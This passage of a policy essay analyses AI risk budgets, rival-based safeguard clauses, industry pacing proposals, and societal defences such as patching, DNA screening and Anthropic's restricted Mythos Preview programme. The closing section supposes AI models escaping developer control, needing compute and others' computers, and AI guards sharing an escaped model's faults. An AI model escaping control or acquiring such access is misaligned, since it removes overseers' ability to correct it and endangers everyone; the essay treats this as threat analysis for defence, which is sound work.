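But if the careful company stays open and weakens its safeguards to match the other four, the total also rises to 0.5%. The figures that justify staying open therefore also justify keeping the safeguards. Weakening them would help only if they were expensive or inconvenient enough to drive customers to the other companies. The company might then do more good with slightly weaker protection and more customers, but it would have to show this, and lowering its prices might be the cheapest way to keep customers.

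For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if weaker safeguards at one company are to leave the total unchanged:

- Malicious users know about the rival's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known model even when a more dangerous one exists, or find an open model too hard to install. Two models with different strengths can also help an attacker more together than either could alone.

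Suppose that 1,000 people a year want help with an attack. If 900 of them use a rival's unprotected model and 100 stay with a well-known company whose safeguards stop 99% of them, 901 people get help. If the company weakens its safeguards until they stop only half, 950 people get help, about 5% more. The company could plausibly call this increase small. But if only 500 people use the rival's model, the same change raises the number who get help from 505 to 750, an increase of almost half. To tell which case applies, the company would need to know how attackers choose between models, but it can observe only those who come to it.

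Other risks depend less on the choices of malicious users. Harm from bad medical advice, or from a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness, grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models, even if a rival's model is just as bad. Most of these harms are too small to be catastrophes, but the same reasoning applies to accidents that could become catastrophic.

The companies' reasoning is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second model with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the total. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. A rival's careless training does not reduce the danger from a company's own model, unless the rival's disaster would have happened anyway and left nothing more to lose.

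Even where the conditions hold, a company has to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold and that the rival's safeguards are weaker, then work out how far it can reduce its own without raising total risk. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Public descriptions of a rival's model may exaggerate its abilities, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, so a company could overestimate the abilities or underestimate the safeguards. Either mistake would make weakening its own safeguards look safer than it is, and competition gives companies a reason to make both.

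The argument that "it would have happened anyway" has also had mixed success in court. Williams and colleagues describe a man who worked in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have saved him. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

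### How small additions accumulate

Clauses about rivals become easier to invoke as capabilities spread. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of lacking adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one lacks them is 23% with five holders and 92% with fifty. Any company whose policy refers to the least protected competitor could then probably find one without adequate safeguards. An open-weight model would be a permanent example, because anyone can remove its safeguards.

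Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and others quickly follow to keep up. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow such a race but not prevent it. If the least careful company's safeguards stop 80% of attackers, others that made the same promise could lower theirs to 81%. If a newcomer then enters with safeguards that stop 60%, they could drop to 61%.

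One principle in European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing technology, but it requires them to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. If regulators apply it consistently, the standard can rise over time but should not fall. The AI companies' clauses make the comparison with a less protected rival, so the standard can fall whenever a worse rival appears.

Safety can also erode gradually. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies each make a decision that adds only a little risk and nobody notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" and warns that many models, none of which crosses a threshold for added risk, may together increase the danger a lot. The warning carries some weight because the Forum is the industry's own association, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

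If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. If they do so every month, and each increase builds on the last, the total more than triples in a year. One company acting alone would have raised it by less than 13%. If a rule allows each company a 1% increase, the total it permits therefore depends on how many companies there are and how often they release models. A company can also get round the rule by splitting an update that would add 10% into ten updates that add 1% each.

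A fixed baseline would prevent this, as it would for open models. The Frontier Model Forum objects that such a baseline could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. A regulator could solve the second problem fairly simply by updating the baseline for those changes but not for changes caused by AI models. The first problem is harder because a single company can't make its competitors use the same baseline or know how much of the total risk budget they have already used.

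The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That could stop a race to the bottom if every developer took part. But it would keep safeguards at their present strength as the number of companies grew, so the total risk could still grow.

### The return to common limits

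By autumn 2026, some people who had argued against restraint by a single company were calling for industry-wide restraint. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

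The legislation would bind companies in a way that their own policies do not. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release or even a training run if they found the risk unacceptable. Before approving another model, a regulator with this power could also consider what every other company was doing, which no company can do reliably for its competitors.

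So far, the proposal binds no one. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps for the industry, is voluntary. The American government has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could help both countries respond to an accident but would not restrict what either builds.

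Anthropic has voluntarily slowed down a little. Mathur reports that it postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and its work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, it will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more powerful ones. The company can end these delays. It issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes after the first were small.

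The delays are also small compared with the gains from faster development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a six-week halt to all work would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old speed. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes the finding harder for others to check.

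Critics doubt that a company can promote restraint while trying to stay ahead. Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because employees and customers value them, and that this works best if Anthropic leads. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company that isn't leading still has some influence.

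A common speed limit would address the fear that a careful company will be overtaken by a careless one, since every developer it covers would slow down together. It would also give developers time to lower p_min before the next dangerous capability appears. But existing capabilities would still spread, and an American law would not apply to Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind.

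## Building defences so that the budget covers more actors

Society can prepare for misuse and accidents so that fewer of them end in catastrophe. A fixed risk budget can then cover more actors, even if none of them becomes more careful. These defences also help against misuse of existing models, which a speed limit on new models does not make harder.

### The defence condition

So far, p has been the yearly probability that a holder causes the catastrophe. To separate out the effect of defences, let p now be the probability of a dangerous act or failure that would cause the catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Let d be the fraction of these acts and failures that get past society's defences. When the risks are small, N holders stay within the budget B if

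N × p × d ≤ B.

Suppose again that the budget is 0.1% a year and p is 0.01%, both invented numbers. Ten holders fit the budget with no defences (d = 1). If their number rises to 90 and p stays the same, d must fall to a ninth, so the defences must stop 89% of dangerous acts and failures.

| Holders | Largest permissible d | Fraction the defences must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | none |
| 90 | 11% | 89% |
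| 810 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 7,290 | 0.14% | 99.86% |

If the number of holders, N, triples every year, society has two years to get from each row to the next. If d only halves each year, the total risk still grows by 50% a year. Restrictions that slowed the spread so that N only doubled each year would hold the total steady, so restrictions and defences can help each other.

A good defence works against every holder, including those unknown to regulators, but if it fails, it may fail against all of them. Suppose a defence stops every attack it was built to stop but has a 5% chance of not working at all against next year's attacks. The average d is then 5%, and the budget covers at most 200 holders. Nobody has measured d for an AI catastrophe, and most of the evidence is about how fast people can build particular defences.

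### Adaptation after a capability has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability while holding fixed how far it has spread. They describe a chain that runs from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to the wider impact, and society can intervene before each of these three stages:

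- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. To hinder criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails, a company can hide its employees' contact details.
- **Defence** keeps the use from causing the initial harm. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open its most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which ones to believe.

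The remedies for an attack on the power grid include backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. A remedy lowers d in the budget if it keeps the damage below the level that counts as a catastrophe.

Three layers of defence that each stop about 52% of what reaches them would together let through about a ninth, which is low enough to offset the rise from ten holders to 90. The share that gets through, d, would probably be higher in practice because the layers would not fail independently.

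Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they have until it ends to prepare. Operators of power stations could rework their security, for example, and software companies could build the newest models into their defensive tools.

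Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back open versions of a new capability for a while, and better forecasts can let preparation start sooner. By early 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She thinks the strategy could still fail if the buffer is too short, several threats arrive at once, or somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

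### How much restriction to keep

Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation, including the premise that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she disagrees that governments should try indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch less and less of what mattered.

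Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want lasting controls to keep such models from terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside restrictions, and recommend that companies release new models in stages to give society time to adapt. They expect restrictions to become less practical as the number of developers grows, and note that restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

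Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, who led the study of open models' marginal risk, are more hostile to restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and that it leaves society dependent on a few providers whose failure would affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences downstream of the model, in places such as email filters and web browsers.

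A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agrees that AI can be misused but points out that controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation. It also argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

These writers disagree more about what to do where there are no defences than about whether defences are valuable. If email filters can catch most fraud, leaving the model open adds little risk. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of a capability when attackers have a strong advantage or when the defence would be too invasive, such as monitoring private messages to detect manipulation. A delay of a few months is also easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided that people use the time to fix weaknesses.

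### Mythos Preview and its defenders

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. On 7 April 2026 it offered the model to selected partners instead, to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 7 April 2026). About fifty organisations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company invited about 150 more in June, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare in over 15 countries. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced tools.

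Giving defenders access lowers d but also creates more accounts that attackers could steal. If wider access raised N × p by 10% and lowered d by 20%, the total risk would fall by 12%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

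Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Specialists checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably counts only finished repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7.

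The backlog of open-source flaws then grew. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while repairs rose from 202 to 217.

At fifteen repairs every eight weeks, the maintainers would need about fifty years to deal with the 4,866 flaws that the ledger lists as reported but not fixed, but the ledger almost certainly misses many repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of repairs in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out what the partners fixed in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total for repairs. VulnCheck also suspects that an error inflates the count of reported flaws.

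The quality of the findings is another problem. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). It had started sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, and had launched a scanner that leaves the checking to them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He confirmed six as minor and rejected 19, which took time he could have spent on real flaws.

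VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and concludes that the warnings about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. That doesn't follow from this number alone, because a successful defence would also leave most of the flaws unexploited. The roughly 1,670 duplicates in the ledger are a worse sign for defenders, because they suggest that other people often find the same flaws and that attackers could too.

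### Repair times and the arrival of open models

Defenders must find and fix a flaw before attackers have models that can find it, and then install the fix before attackers use it to work out where the flaw was.

In hacking, open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, which is how long the first race has lasted. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In August, only four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it on one test.

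Installing a repair can take up most of that time. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* gives Microsoft's figures for different kinds of system:

| System | Typical time to install a repair |
|---|---|
| Windows workstations | about two weeks |
| Windows servers | over a month |
| Linux servers and macOS applications | can exceed ten weeks |
| Network appliances | can exceed a year |

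If a maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and the owner of a Linux server takes ten to install it, a four-month buffer leaves about five weeks to find, check and report the flaw. Many network appliances will miss the deadline no matter how early someone finds the flaw. The times for workstations and Windows servers are medians, so half the installations take longer.

The second race lasts days. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious, newly exploited flaws and found that exploitation began an average of three days after publication. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median time to patch is 87 days, even for flaws known to be under attack. Google has found at least one criminal or state operation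 that turns a new patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

How quickly a fix spreads depends heavily on who installs it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites after the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed a serious flaw on 21 October 2026. On five networks where the hosting company installs updates, 96% of the sites had the fix within two days. On cloud servers whose owners must install updates themselves, 13% had the fix after two days and 23% after two weeks. The American government listed the flaw as exploited by attackers after five days.

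Automatic updates therefore look like one of the cheapest ways to lower d, though patches can themselves disrupt systems. IPinfo cites an American official who said that patching had prevented some systems from restarting during an outage at the National Security Agency. Hasty repairs may also be incomplete. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026) describes a Terra Security analysis in which the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3% in a few months.

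Defenders can start by repairing the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. But only around 200 of the year's 95,000 catalogued flaws had appeared on the American government's list of exploited ones. Rapid7 says that the surge in discovery has not yet brought a similar surge in attacks. Repairing the likeliest targets first makes sense while attackers remain so selective, but it would protect less if cheap AI let them try thousands of flaws that were previously not worth the effort.

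### Can the strongest models protect against weaker ones?

The leading companies have better models than most attackers and enough computing power to run many more copies. If a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one could find, and people fix them all in time, the weaker model has no flaws left to exploit. This is the best reason to give defenders early access.

The defender's advantage shrinks when its model and the attacker's find different flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The defender has a 99% chance of repairing each flaw, and the attacker's weaker model independently has a 10% chance of finding it. On average, one flaw is both open and known to the attacker, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If the defender's chance of repairing each flaw rises to 99.9%, the attacker still has an almost 10% chance of getting in. In practice,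 the two models' findings would probably overlap more than this, which would lower these figures.

The harm from one successful attack depends on the system. If a catastrophe requires an attacker to disable hundreds of power stations at once, repairing 96% of them may prevent it. But repairing 96% of a thousand laboratories still leaves forty open, and that matters if breaking into any one of them would be enough.

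A well-protected network may also be weaker than its owner thinks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A defender could use such a model to find the same routes first, but would have to close them before open models caught up.

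### Slower defences in biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update human immune systems that way, and a vaccine against one pathogen may do nothing against the next. In a Type-1 vulnerability such as Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", a single release is enough to devastate civilization.

Some biological defences work before an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Pilz and colleagues suggest such screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, because it could stop an attacker who already has the necessary knowledge. Screening has to cover nearly every supplier. Even if nineteen of twenty companies screen perfectly, an attacker who knows which one doesn't can order there. Screening against known pathogens may also miss a new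 one, and an attacker may divide an order among several companies.

Once a disease is spreading, how much the other defences can achieve depends on the speed of the response. If cases double every week, an outbreak grows from 100 cases to about 100 million in twenty weeks. A monitoring system that detects this outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gives responders between six and seven more weeks. The extra time helps with isolating patients and distributing masks, but it is too short to develop a vaccine at the COVID-19 pace. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

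Toner therefore recommends preparations that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. These preparations take years, much longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones, so governments would have to start before a dangerous capability appears.

Better AI may not remove the attacker's advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that if someone designs a toxic agent with a protein model, even a much more capable model may not easily find a cure. Defenders also have to put a cure through safety trials, manufacture it and deliver it, while an attacker has no such obligations. This makes delaying access more valuable in biology than in software, where a repair can be ready in weeks.

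### Models outside human control

Toner does not apply adaptation buffers to AI takeover. People have long adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do discuss a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient. They suggest keeping AI out of high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials for new medicines. They also suggest requiring human approval for some decisions, as a 2023 American bill would have done for launching nuclear weapons. Government agencies could also remove an AI system that was making harmful decisions for a company.

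These measures wouldn't stop a model that had escaped its developer, but some defences against criminals might. The model would need computing power and probably access to other people's computers, so fixing software vulnerabilities and having cloud companies check their customers' identities would hinder it. DNA screening works whether a person or a model places the order. The threat of prison, which deters some human attackers, probably wouldn't deter a model.

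Using AI systems as guards is riskier against an escaped model than against human attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that advanced models that are hard to control would also be hard to use for defence. A guard trained by the same method as the escaped model might have the same fault. Careful developers could also lose their technical lead by spending more effort on safety.

The danger may also begin before a model is released. Lawfare warns that rules focused on deployment could miss serious risks from companies' internal use of their models. A model inside its developer's network may already have access to code, chips and staff, so defences elsewhere in society would help only after the developer's own have failed. Software engineers can learn from each break-in and fix what went wrong, but nobody would be able to make repairs after a permanent loss of control.
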